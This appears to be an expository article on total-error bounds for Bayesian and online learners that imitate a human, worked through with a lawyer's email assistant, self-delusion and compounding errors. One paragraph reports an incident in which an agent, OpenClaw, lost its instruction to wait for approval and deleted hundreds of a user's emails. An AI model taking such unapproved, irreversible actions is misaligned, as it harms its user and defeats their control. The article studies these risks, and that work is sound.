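# Bounds on the total error of Bayesian and online learners that imitate a human

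## A learner that stands in for a human

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the imitator, learns how to act by observing the choices of a demonstrator, usually a human. The imitator picks actions in the demonstrator's place and has no score to maximise. Its aim, according to *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), is for events to run much as they would have if the demonstrator had been in charge throughout.

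Theorists have proved two kinds of guarantee for such programs, using the same few definitions for both. The first limits the total error, over its lifetime, of a learner that predicts the demonstrator by averaging over many candidate models. The second covers imitators that act for themselves and hand the decision back to the human when their models disagree.

### Actions, observations, policies

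An assistant that answers a professional's mail is a convenient example, since half of it already exists. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes letting AI agents from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic sort his inbox and flag the messages that need a reply. The agents also draft replies unprompted, but he rejects every draft because he wants to know what goes out in his name. An imitator would answer those messages in his place.

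Suppose the professional is a lawyer. At each time step, someone picks an action, such as a reply accepting or declining a meeting, and the world returns an observation, such as the next message. The history is everything done and observed so far. A policy assigns a probability π(a | h) to each possible action a after each possible history h. Cohen and colleagues also record whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose each action.

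The rule takes the whole history as its input, not just the latest message, because a lawyer's answer to a client in March may depend on something the client wrote in January. Because the input includes the whole history, it never repeats, so a learner cannot just tally what the lawyer did before in the same situation.

### Why the target is a probability

People do not always answer the same question the same way. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for fussy clients. Many clients want variety from night to night, so she mixes her choices. She works by intuition and could not write down the proportions.

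*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely language models can reproduce individual people's survey answers. The researchers asked 1,052 adults questions from a standard American social survey and repeated them two weeks later. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. A language model given each person's two-hour interview and other survey answers matched the participants' answers 72.8% of the time, and a model with extra training on other participants' answers reached 75.2%.

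The 79.5% is a benchmark that a learner can exceed. Suppose someone gives one of two answers with probability 0.884, independently each time. Two of that person's answers agree about 79.5% of the time, while a guesser who always names the more common answer is right 88.4% of the time. Even that guesser, who knows the person's habits completely, misses more than one answer in nine. The benchmark also comes from survey answers, which may not be representative of letters to clients. Some of the inconsistency may be real changes of mind, but these have the same effect on a learner that cannot foresee them.

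Counting wrong guesses is therefore a poor way to judge an imitator. If the lawyer accepts 70% of invitations of a certain sort, the best possible guesser says "accept" every time and continues to be wrong about 30% of them indefinitely. It would also be a bad stand-in, because it would accept meetings the lawyer would have declined. The imitator should instead try to predict the probability of acceptance, 0.7. A predicted probability is accurate within ε (epsilon, a small number chosen in advance) if it differs from the true probability by at most ε. For example, a prediction of 0.66 is accurate within 0.05 but not within 0.01.

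### Averaging over models of the human

The learner does not know the lawyer's policy, so it starts with a model class, a finite or countably infinite list of candidate policies. It gives each candidate a positive prior weight w, the candidate's share of belief before any data, and these weights add up to 1. After each of the lawyer's choices, the learner multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the choice, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The rescaled weights are the posterior. The Bayesian mixture is the average of all the candidates' forecasts, with each forecast weighted by its candidate's current weight.

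Two models are enough to do this by hand. Model A gives the lawyer a 0.8 probability of accepting an invitation, and model B gives 0.4. A starts with weight 0.25 and B with 0.75, so the mixture's first forecast of "accept" is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. The lawyer accepts, which changes A's weight to 0.25 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.4 and B's to 0.75 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.6. Suppose the lawyer then accepts a second invitation and declines a third.

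| After | Weight of A | Weight of B | Next forecast of "accept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no data | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| accept | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| accept | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0.629 |
| decline | 0.308 | 0.692 | 0.523 |

Each acceptance doubles the odds of A against B, and each refusal divides them by three. A refusal doesn't rule A out, since a lawyer who follows A declines one invitation in five. A learner that discarded each model at its first wrong guess would therefore sooner or later discard the true one, although that rule works when the demonstrator has no randomness. If A is true, the evidence still favours it on average. After twenty invitations, the natural logarithm of the odds has a mean of about 5.6, which corresponds to odds of about 270 to 1.

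The example also shows what can happen without realizability, the assumption that the demonstrator's true policy is in the model class and so has a prior weight, w(true), above zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines realizability in the same way for models of a whole environment. If the lawyer instead accepts 60% of invitations, neither A nor B is right. The odds then drift slowly towards B, and the forecast settles near 0.4, which is further from the truth than the learner's initial forecast of 0.5.

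One way to make the assumption plausible is to use a very large class. Cohen and colleagues mention the class of all programs that compute a policy, with each program's prior weight proportional to 2^−length, where length is in bits. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so under this prior a policy with K = 1,000 has a weight of roughly 2^−1000. K depends on the programming language. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that switching between any two given languages changes K by at most a constant, but that the choice of languages can make the difference for any single object arbitrarily large.

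### Measuring the gap

The theory uses two measures of error throughout. The squared error at one step is the sum, over all actions, of the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. If A is true, the first forecast in the table has a squared error of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The total prediction error is the expected sum of the squared errors over all time steps.

The second measure starts from log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what then happened. The loss is zero if that probability was 1 and large if it was tiny. The KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. For the first forecast it is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.193, slightly more than the squared error of 0.18. The KL divergence is never less than the squared error, so any upper limit on it also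 limits the squared error. It depends on the order of the two distributions. It is 0.335 per invitation when predicting with B while A is true, and 0.382 when the two are swapped.

### Predicting, acting and asking

Three questions about such a learner are easy to confuse, and answering one does not answer the others.

One question is how well the learner predicts the human while the human is still acting. The lawyer writes every reply, and the learner only makes forecasts that nobody else sees. Each reply gives the learner new data, and a bad forecast doesn't affect the next message.

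Once the assistant sends its own replies, they affect what people write back. One curt answer to a client can start a quarrel that the lawyer would never have had, and the assistant has no record of how the lawyer handles quarrels. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) traces the growth of errors in imitation to this inability to recover after a first mistake. Forecasts that were accurate within 0.01 on the lawyer's own correspondence are no evidence of accuracy on threads that the lawyer would not have started. Data also become scarce, because the assistant learns about the lawyer only from the replies that the lawyer still writes.

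A query is a step at which the imitator lets the demonstrator choose the action and learns from the choice. An assistant that imitates a lawyer can copy the lawyer perfectly by querying at every message, but then it saves no work, and if it never queries, it saves all the work but learns nothing. A guarantee about the learner's conduct is therefore of no use without one about the number of queries. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) treat the two as separate objectives and require an algorithm to meet both.

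### One run, and no second

Acting is even riskier in an environment that cannot be reset. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two self-driving programs, one that gets a new car after every crash and one that has only a single car. The first is in a resetting environment. Earlier formal work on imitation dealt with environments of this kind, in which the learner goes through many separate episodes of the same sort and a disaster spoils only one of them. Their example of a non-resetting environment, a sales representative who emails potential clients, is close to the lawyer's inbox. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate everything clients might want.

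A harmless trial may reveal little about the real run, as an accident in February 2026 shows. Summer Yue, director of alignment at a Meta safety laboratory, told an AI agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she approved. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the routine had worked for weeks on what Yue called a toy inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its working record, and it lost the instruction in the process. It then deleted hundreds of messages. A learner that imitates a human also has to move from trials where failure is harmless to a run where mistakes matter, although OpenClaw was not imitating Yue and its failure did not come from a wrong probability.

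Much of learning theory considers a learner successful if its average error per step falls to zero. This is reasonable when mistakes can be repaired, since a long good stretch makes up for a bad start. Plaut and colleagues object that a car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They also point out that some of the literature judges a learner's actions only in the situations it actually reaches. By that measure, a learner that ruins everything in its first step counts as successful from then on, because no later action could have done better.

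The average chance of ruin per message can fall towards zero even as ruin becomes almost certain. Suppose that the assistant, if it has done no lasting damage so far, ruins the lawyer's practice at message t with probability 1/(t + 1). Over the first 999 messages that chance averages about 0.65%, and the average keeps falling towards zero as more messages arrive. But the probability that the practice survives all 999 is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 999/1000, which is 1 in 1,000. If the chance at message t is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the probability of survival stays above one half however many messages arrive. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, take a product of this kind, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, as the quantity to maximise.

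In both cases the chance of ruin at a single message tends to zero, but the first series adds up to infinity and the second to about 0.64. The probability of ever reaching ruin is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so a lifetime sum of 0.02 would cap it at 2%, while an average that tends to zero does not cap it. A comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the work of Cohen and colleagues, connects the difficulty with randomness. Probabilities that tend to zero can still have an infinite sum, but not if each of them is either 0 or 1.

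A finite total error also limits the number of inaccurate forecasts. If the total prediction error is at most 5, the expected number of steps at which some probability is off by more than 0.1 is at most 5/0.1², or 500. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives a version of this bound for a single run, and with the same numbers the chance of more than 10,000 such steps is at most 5%. Neither bound limits when these steps occur, so one could come after ten years of faultless mail.

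## The bound on a Bayesian mixture's total prediction error

If the demonstrator's true policy is in the model class, the total prediction error of a Bayesian mixture is at most ln(1/w(true)), where w(true) is the true policy's prior weight, no matter how long the learner predicts. For example, if that weight is one in a thousand, the total is at most 6.9. The two invitation models are enough to illustrate the proof. Model A gives "accept" a probability of 0.8 and has a prior weight of 0.25. Model B gives "accept" a probability of 0.4 and has a prior weight of 0.75.

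### The derivation

The mixture also gives a probability to a whole run of choices. If the lawyer accepts twice and then declines, model A gives this run a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and B gives it 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. The mixture's probability is the weighted average, 0.25 × 0.128 + 0.75 × 0.096 = 0.104. (Multiplying the mixture's three forecasts, 0.5 × 0.56 × 0.371, gives the same number.) Neither term in the average is negative, so the mixture's probability is at least A's term, 0.032. In general, the mixture gives every sequence at least w(true) times its true probability. This property is called dominance, and Hutter derives nearly all his results in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* from it.

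Dominance means that the true probability of a sequence, divided by the mixture's probability, is at most 1/w(true). The logarithm of this ratio is the mixture's excess log loss, the amount by which its total log loss on the sequence exceeds the true model's, so the excess is at most ln(1/w(true)). For the three invitations, the excess is ln(0.128/0.104), or 0.21, and the bound is ln 4, or 1.39. This argument doesn't depend on which model is true. As Sterkenburg shows, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any model in the class by at most the logarithm of 1/w for that model, on every sequence and without averaging.

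The average of the excess over the sequences that the true policy would produce is the KL divergence over the whole horizon, so this divergence is also at most ln(1/w(true)). By the chain rule, the KL divergence over n steps equals the sum of the expected KL divergences at each step, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm of a product is a sum.

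It remains to show that the squared error at a step is at most the KL divergence at that step. With two actions, let y be the true probability of one of them and z the predicted probability. The squared error is 2(y − z)². Subtract it from the KL divergence and vary z. The difference is zero at z = y, and its slope is (z − y) × (1/(z(1 − z)) − 4). Since z(1 − z) is never more than 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore falls until z reaches y and rises afterwards, so it never drops below zero. For more than two actions, Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, sorts the actions into those the mixture overrates and those it underrates, and treats each group as one action. The grouping cannot raise the KL divergence or lower the squared error, so the two-action case settles the general one. Altogether:

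total prediction error ≤ total KL divergence ≤ ln(1/w(true))

The updating rule explains why the total is finite. The true model's current weight is its prior weight multiplied by the ratio of the data's true probability to its probability under the mixture. The excess log loss so far is therefore the logarithm of the factor by which the true model's weight has grown. In the example, A's weight grew from 0.25 to 0.308, a factor of 1.23, and ln 1.23 is again 0.21. A weight cannot exceed 1, so A's can grow at most fourfold, which limits the excess to ln 4, or 1.39. Forecasts that differ from the truth shift weight towards the true model on average, so the cap on its weight also limits the total error. If A is true, the expected excess approaches 1.39 in the long run, and the total squared error ends up between 0.88 and 1.33.

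### Every computable policy

Ray Solomonoff, who founded this theory of prediction, proved the bound in 1978 for the class of all computable distributions. If each distribution has a prior weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, then ln(1/w(true)) equals K ln 2 for the true distribution's K, or about 0.69 per bit. The class is so large that realizability is a mild assumption, but no program can compute the resulting mixture exactly.

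The literature gives this limit in two forms that differ by a factor of two. Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008) restates his theorem for sequences of zeros and ones with a limit of about ½ K ln 2, and Hutter's *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (2000) quotes it that way. Solomonoff sums only the squared error in the probability of a one. Hutter's later papers add the squared error in the probability of a zero, which is always the same size, so their limit is K ln 2. For example, the mixture's first forecast for the lawyer is 0.5 when the true probability is 0.8, which gives a squared error of 0.09 by Solomonoff's count and 0.18 when summed over both actions.

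In an inbox, other people's messages come between the lawyer's choices. Solomonoff also covers this case, with a learner that receives questions and predicts only the answers. The bound, summed over symbols, is again K ln 2, but K now measures only the rule that produces the answers. The learner does not need a model of the clients, because in the derivation above the probabilities of their messages would appear in both the true probability and the mixture's, and cancel.

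### Wrong guesses and other losses

A small squared error is useful mainly because it leads to good decisions. The simplest decision is to guess the action the learner considers most probable, and each wrong guess counts as one mistake.

Suppose first that the demonstrator never acts at random. Whenever the mixture's guess is wrong, the mixture gave the actual choice a probability of at most one half, which means a log loss of at least ln 2. The true model has no log loss, so the mixture's total log loss is at most ln(1/w(true)), and the number of mistakes is at most log₂(1/w(true)). With 1,024 equally weighted models, the mixture makes at most ten mistakes, however many choices it predicts. Hutter shows that this bound cannot be improved in general. If the 1,024 models cover every possible run of ten yes-or-no choices, then any deterministic way of guessing gets all ten wrong under one of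 the models.

With a demonstrator who does act at random, even a predictor who knows the true policy makes mistakes. Let E be the expected number of those unavoidable mistakes and S the mixture's total prediction error up to the same point. Hutter proves that the mixture's expected number of extra mistakes is at most

S + √(4ES + S²)

Suppose the lawyer accepts 70% of invitations and the true model has a prior weight of 1/1,000, so S is at most 6.9. Over 10,000 invitations, the informed predictor makes 3,000 mistakes and the mixture makes at most 295 more. Over a million invitations, the informed predictor makes 300,000 mistakes and the mixture makes at most about 2,900 more. The maximum excess keeps growing in absolute terms but falls from 10% to 1% of the unavoidable mistakes.

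For this lawyer, the general formula overstates the growth in extra mistakes. A bad forecast causes an extra mistake only if it changes which action looks most probable, and when the true probability is 0.7, the forecast must be off by at least 0.2 to change that. Hutter's bound for such cases is ln(1/w(true))/0.2², which limits the extra mistakes to 173 over any number of invitations. The general formula needs the square root for choices that are close to a coin toss, where small errors can keep changing the guess. Guessing the less probable action does little harm in those cases, because the other action is almost as likely to be wrong.

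In many decisions, some mistakes are worse than others. Hutter gives the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. Sunglasses bring a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain, while the umbrella brings a loss of 0.1 in the sun and 0.3 in the rain. The umbrella is the better choice when the probability of rain exceeds one eighth, so a forecaster who named only the likelier weather would often give bad advice. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* extends the formula to every loss that stays between 0 and 1. E becomes the expected loss of the informed decision-maker, and the total KL divergence, which is also at most ln(1/w(true)), replaces S. An earlier bound by Merhav and Feder depends on the number of steps instead of on E. For the 10,000 invitations, it would allow 372 extra mistakes instead of 295.

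All of this assumes that the decision does not affect what happens next. That is reasonable when the decision is whether to carry an umbrella, and for an assistant that only forecasts.

No predictor can do much better than the mixture under every model in the class. Hutter constructs model classes in which every deterministic predictor makes at least half as many extra mistakes as the formula allows under some true model. He also proves that no predictor can do better than the mixture under one model in the class without doing worse under another. A designer can shift the error between models by choosing different prior weights but cannot remove it.

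### How many bad forecasts

A step at which some probability is off by more than ε adds at least ε² to the total prediction error. The expected number of such steps is therefore at most

ln(1/w(true)) / ε²

The formula contains neither the number of steps nor the number of possible actions, but it gives very large numbers for a human being. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for the lawyer's policy has a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Then ln(1/w(true)) is 6.9 × 10^8, and with ε = 0.1 the expected number of bad forecasts is at most about 7 × 10^10. A lawyer who answered one message per second without a break would need 2,200 years to write that many replies. At a hundred messages a day, it would take 1.9 million years. For choices between just two actions, the bound is half as high, because both probabilities are then off by the same amount. Reducing ε to 0.01 makes the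 bound a hundred times higher.

So the theorem allows a learner that starts from nothing to forecast badly throughout the lawyer's career. It gives only an upper limit, and the actual number of bad forecasts may be far lower. But noise does make each bit slow to learn, as a dice game in Hutter's paper illustrates. A dealer has two dice, one with four white faces and two black ones, the other with the colours reversed, and chooses which to throw each time by a fixed hidden rule. A player stakes $3 on a colour and gets back $5 if it comes up. Someone who knows the rule gains 33 cents a round on average. A player who relies on the mixture over all computable rules is guaranteed to be ahead, in expectation, only after about 229 rounds for every bit in the description of the game.

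### What earlier data saves

The bound also applies after a mixture has seen some data, because restarting it with its current weights as the new prior weights does not change its forecasts. The expected error from then on is therefore at most the logarithm of 1 over the true model's current weight. After the lawyer's two acceptances, A's weight was 0.571, which lowered the limit on expected future error from 1.39 to 0.56. Data lowers this limit on average, but a single observation can raise it, as the lawyer's subsequent refusal did, to 1.18.

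In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) bound the error that remains after the learner has seen some data, for the class of all computable distributions. They replace K with the length of the shortest program that computes the true distribution with those data as input, plus the few bits needed to state how much data there is, and a constant. In their example, a sequence repeats one picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with 24 bits of colour each. If the picture is random, the original bound allows an error proportional to its 6.3 million bits. But anyone who has seen the picture once can predict the rest, and the new bound falls to a small constant after the first copy.

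The lawyer's policy is similar, because much of any program for it would describe things that lawyers, or people in general, have in common, such as English, office hours and how to decline politely. A learner that has already learned those from other people's records has only the remainder to learn. The table shows how the limit depends on the size of that remainder, with ε = 0.1.

| Bits still to learn | Limit on bad forecasts | Time to write that many replies, at 100 a day |
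|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000,000 | 69 billion | 1.9 million years |
| 1,000,000 | 69 million | 1,900 years |
| 10,000 | 690,000 | 19 years |
| 1,000 | 69,000 | 1.9 years |

The guarantee would restrict something within a decade only if earlier data left no more than about 5,300 bits, roughly the information in a paragraph or two of plain text. The theorem does not show how many bits would remain.

Other people's records help only to the extent that they shorten the description of this person. Solomonoff considers a learner that has answered questions about algebra until its errors are small and then gets questions about linguistics. Its errors increase again, because a program that can answer both kinds of question is much longer than one that can answer only algebra questions. A lawyer who takes a first criminal case after twenty years of contract work would pose the same problem for a learner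 imitating that lawyer.

Two papers connect the idea to trained systems. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026), the learner uses a set of past sequences to reweight entire priors, then starts on a new sequence with the improved mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) describes language model training in terms of such a mixture. If a sufficiently flexible network minimises its expected log loss over sequences from many sources, it makes the same forecasts as the mixture over those sources, with each source's prior weight equal to its share of the training sequences. For such a network, w(true) would depend on how often people like the lawyer appear in the training data. Real networks only approximate this ideal, so the bound does not apply to them unchanged.

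### Averaging against betting on one model

According to *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, the exact mixture over a huge class is often impossible to compute, and even a good approximation takes a lot of computation. A common shortcut is to predict with only the model that currently has the highest weight. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, observe that many standard methods amount to this, including the usual way of fitting a neural network with a penalty for complexity.

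The shortcut also provably has a finite total error if the true model is in the class, but the bound is proportional to 1/w(true) instead of its logarithm. If the true model has a weight of one in a thousand, the bound is in the thousands instead of 6.9. For a policy that takes a billion bits to describe, 1/w(true) has about 300 million digits.

One of their examples shows that the gap is real. In a version adapted to the lawyer's inbox, there are N equally weighted deterministic models. The true model predicts that the lawyer will accept every invitation. Of the others, the first predicts that she will decline every invitation, the second that she will accept the first and decline the rest, and so on. Each false model predicts correctly until the first invitation it predicts she will decline. She accepts that invitation, an outcome to which the model gave probability zero, so the model's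 weight drops to zero after this one error.

All the models that have not yet erred are tied for most credible. If a learner follows one of them and breaks ties unluckily, at each step it picks the model that is about to fail, making N − 1 wrong forecasts in a row. Poland and Hutter also analyse a more careful variant, which compares the best model that predicts "accept" with the best one that predicts "decline". These two are also tied, so the forecast is 50% at each of the N − 1 steps.

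The mixture does much better because its prediction depends on how many models predict each outcome. While k models remain, only one of them predicts a refusal, so the mixture gives a refusal a probability of 1/k.

| Number of models, N | Total prediction error of the mixture | Its limit, ln N | Total prediction error of the careful single-model learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
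| 1,000 | 1.29 | 6.9 | 499.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.29 | 13.8 | 499,999.5 |

The shortcut is not always this bad. In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, the truth is a fair coin and the false models are coins that land heads with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on. The single-model learner's total error still grows in proportion to the number of models, but it consists of a very long series of small, steadily shrinking errors, which Poland and Hutter consider tolerable in practice. Earlier work had already shown that a condition on the prior weights guarantees this milder behaviour for independent draws from a fixed distribution, such as coin tosses, but that guarantee does not cover a lawyer whose replies depend on the whole history.

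### When the errors come, and what they cost

In the example with 1,000 models, the mixture's total error is small, but its largest errors come late. Its forecasts are accurate to within 0.1 for the first 991 invitations, but not for the next eight. The worst forecast is the last of these, at invitation 999, when the mixture gives a refusal a probability of one half after 998 acceptances in a row. After that, its forecasts are exactly right.

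Solomonoff concluded from his theorem that the errors in individual forecasts must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of steps so far. Poland and Hutter reject that inference because the errors need not decrease steadily, and the example supports them. Chernov and colleagues add that for the class of all computable distributions, nothing useful can be said about the error at a particular step, whereas in simple cases such as repeated coin tosses the error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the lawyer's inbox, late errors would tend to occur when new kinds of message arrive and models that have made the same predictions for years suddenly make different ones.

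The bound also applies only to the average over everything the lawyer might do, so the total error on a particular run can exceed it. On some Martin-Löf random sequences (those that pass every computable test of randomness), the forecasts of a mixture over all computable distributions never settle on the true probabilities. The sequences where this happens have total probability zero. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (Milovanov, 2020) avoids these failures with a predictor that uses the computable distribution that best explains the data so far. This predictor's total error is finite in expectation and on every Martin-Löf random sequence.

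Squared error treats a forecast about lunch the same as one about a client's confidential file. Hutter's loss bound allows for different stakes, but it requires rescaling losses so that the worst possible loss is 1. Suppose that ruining the practice is a million times as bad as botching a meeting, and that someone who knew the true policy would lose nothing. With a prior weight of 1/1,000, the bound limits the expected loss to 13.8, which allows for nearly 14 million botched meetings or 13 ruins of the practice.

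The limit also depends on the programming language, as K does. Switching languages can raise K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two. If the translator is 100,000 bits long, the limit on bad forecasts at ε = 0.1 can rise by up to 6.9 million. That is small next to a limit of 69 billion, but it is ten times the limit for a learner with only 10,000 bits left to learn. Solomonoff regarded the choice of language as an opportunity. A designer can build useful concepts into the language as short commands, which gives every policy that relies on them a shorter program and a higher prior weight.

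## Why a bound on prediction does not yet bound action

The bound of ln(1/w(true)) applies to a learner that makes predictions while the lawyer writes every reply. Putting the learner in the lawyer's place creates three difficulties. First, the inbox also contains other people's messages, which may follow no pattern that a program could find. Second, some of the recorded replies are now the learner's own, so they are not evidence about the lawyer. Third, the learner's mistakes lead to correspondence that the lawyer would never have had. The first difficulty can be fully solved while the lawyer still writes the replies, and the second has a simple remedy. The results below address the third only when the learner can start again many times.

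### Predicting the lawyer but not the clients

The learner can avoid the first difficulty by averaging over policies only. Its candidates then assign probabilities only to the lawyer's replies, so the updating rule uses the replies alone. The probabilities of the clients' messages cancel, as they do when Solomonoff's learner predicts only answers, and the total prediction error is at most ln(1/w(true)) in every environment, as long as the lawyer picks the actions. This holds even if the clients change their habits or choose their messages to make the lawyer hard to predict. Cohen and colleagues set up their learner this way. They consider it unremarkable that the learner needs no assumptions about the environment, because an imitator doesn't need to learn how the environment works.

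A learner that predicts the whole stream, including the messages, loses this protection. Suppose clients mark 90% of their invitations as routine and the rest as urgent, and the lawyer accepts 80% of both kinds. One joint model combines the right policy, A, with a 50% chance of each mark, while another combines the wrong policy, B, which accepts only 40%, with the right frequency of marks. On average, each reply shifts the log odds towards the first model by 0.335, but each mark shifts them towards the second by 0.368. The learner therefore comes to favour the second model and forecasts a 40% chance of acceptance. A mixture over policies would settle on A, because the marks would not affect its weights.

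Neither joint model is exactly right in this example. A class of all computable distributions would also include the right combination if the clients follow some computable law, but there is no guarantee that real clients do. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, examine how a universal predictor of the whole stream performs when only some of the bits follow a rule. Their example is classifying video files as colour or black-and-white films. The classification rule may be short, but any realistic distribution over films is likely to be very complex, and Solomonoff's original bound depends on the complexity of both together.

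Earlier work had shown that the predictor's errors on the rule-governed bits tend to zero, but not how fast. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove the first explicit bounds on these errors, in terms of the length k of a program for the rule. The table omits constant factors. Its last row is for a mixture conditioned on the inputs, like the mixture over policies above.

| What the rule fixes | Predictor | Limit on the sum of squared errors | Growth of the limit from k = 10 to k = 20 |
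|---|---|---|---|
| Any computable pattern of bits | Whole stream | k⁴ × 4^k | 17 million-fold |
| The label of each input, within a fixed time limit | Whole stream | k³ × (log k)⁴ | 23-fold |
| The label of each input | Conditioned on the inputs | k | Twofold |

It is an open question whether the exponential limit for general patterns can be reduced to a polynomial one. Classifiers, which label each input, are easier because of an old argument about majorities. The learner starts with about 2^k candidate programs and predicts the label that most of the remaining candidates give. Each time that label is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates are eliminated, which can happen at most about k times. This argument works only if all the candidates agree on which bits are labels. Candidates for a general pattern may disagree, because one may fix a bit that another leaves free.

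The sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit. For suitable inputs, the whole-stream predictor's total error over N labels is at least proportional to log N/(log log N)² for infinitely many N, even if the classifier gives every input the label 0. This is more serious for acting than for forecasting, because a learner that samples its answer from its forecast is wrong with a probability equal to the error itself, not its square. Its expected number of wrong answers can therefore grow without limit, even if somebody corrects each one. The conditioned mixture, however, keeps the sum of the unsquared errors below k ln 2 plus a constant for any inputs.

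All these results concern rules that determine the answer with certainty, so they do not cover a lawyer who accepts 70% of invitations of a certain kind. For such a lawyer, the mixture over policies still satisfies the bound of ln(1/w(true)), but that bound applies only to squared errors.

### The learner's own replies as evidence

Once the assistant writes replies, it must decide what to learn from them. Suppose the lawyer follows model A and the assistant starts, as before, with a weight of 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B. It draws each reply at random from the mixture's forecast, then updates its weights as if the lawyer had written the reply. The mixture first gives "accept" a probability of 0.5, and the assistant happens to draw "decline", which raises B's weight to 0.90. Two more refusals raise it to 0.96 and then 0.99, so the assistant becomes almost sure of a false model without seeing any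 reply from the lawyer.

The assistant may instead happen to accept a few times and become convinced of A. In the long run, it behaves exactly as if it had picked one model at random at the start, with the prior weights as probabilities, and followed that model from then on. It therefore becomes certain of B with probability 0.75, although A is true. The dominance property from the derivation still holds, but it guarantees only a probability of at least w(true) that the assistant behaves like the lawyer throughout. For a policy that takes a billion bits to describe, this lower bound is 2^−1,000,000,000.

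Occasional replies from the real lawyer may not correct this. When the assistant is nearly certain of B, each of its own replies shifts the log odds towards B by 0.382 on average, and each of the lawyer's replies shifts them towards A by 0.335. The lawyer would have to write more than 53% of the replies to reverse the drift.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this effect self-delusion and trace it to information that the demonstrator has and the imitator lacks. In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model fitted to records of the expert correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize. An imitator without the expert's knowledge has to choose a box at random. If it applies the same inference to its own choice, it predicts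 the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

The remedy is to leave the probability of the imitator's own action out of the update while still updating on what happens next. In the language of causal inference, the imitator treats its action as an intervention. It then learns nothing about where the prize is from its own choice to open a box, but it does learn from finding a frog inside.

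Ortega and colleagues also tried both rules on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and picks it 60% of the time, and picks each other arm 10% of the time. They ran the imitator three times under each rule, with twenty rounds per run. When the imitator counted its own choices as evidence, it came to favour a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of these it chose the same wrong arm 19 times, although it received only five payouts in the twenty rounds. When it treated its choices as interventions, it came to favour the best arm in all three runs. Six short runs are weak evidence by themselves, but their results agree with the exact calculation for the two invitation models.

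Cohen and colleagues' learner updates its weights only at steps where the demonstrator chose the action. In the lawyer's inbox, A would keep its weight of 0.25 until the lawyer answered a message. This rule prevents self-delusion, but it discards more information than Ortega and colleagues' remedy does. Because the candidate policies don't predict observations, even finding the frog would leave their weights unchanged.

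Self-delusion disappears if the observations include everything relevant that the expert knows. An inbox seldom does, since a lawyer's reply may depend on a phone call. More recordings do not solve the problem. If the imitator's first action differs from the one on a recording, the recording no longer shows what would have come next. Another recording that starts with the imitator's action may come from a case with different hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose training in which the learner acts, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done in the situation the learner has reached. They point out that an older algorithm, DAgger, uses the same kind of expert answer for a different reason.

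### One mistake leads to the next

The ln(1/w(true)) bound on prediction does not yet bound action because it does not cover the effect of mistakes on later situations. For example, suppose the mixture gives a 1% probability to sending out a file that the lawyer would never send. While the lawyer acts, this forecast adds only about 0.01 to the log loss. An assistant that acts on the same forecast sends the file on one such occasion in a hundred, and must then act in the situation that results.

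Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast such mistakes can accumulate. If a learner errs with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert reaches, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, where the loss per step is at most 1. For example, an assistant might err once in 1,000 replies as long as the thread has gone the way the lawyer would have taken it. If every reply after the first error is also wrong, the expected number of wrong replies in a thread of 100 messages is 4.9, compared with 0.1 if errors did not affect later replies. In a thread of 200 messages it is 18.8, almost four times as many, because a longer thread makes an error more likely and leaves more replies to follow it.

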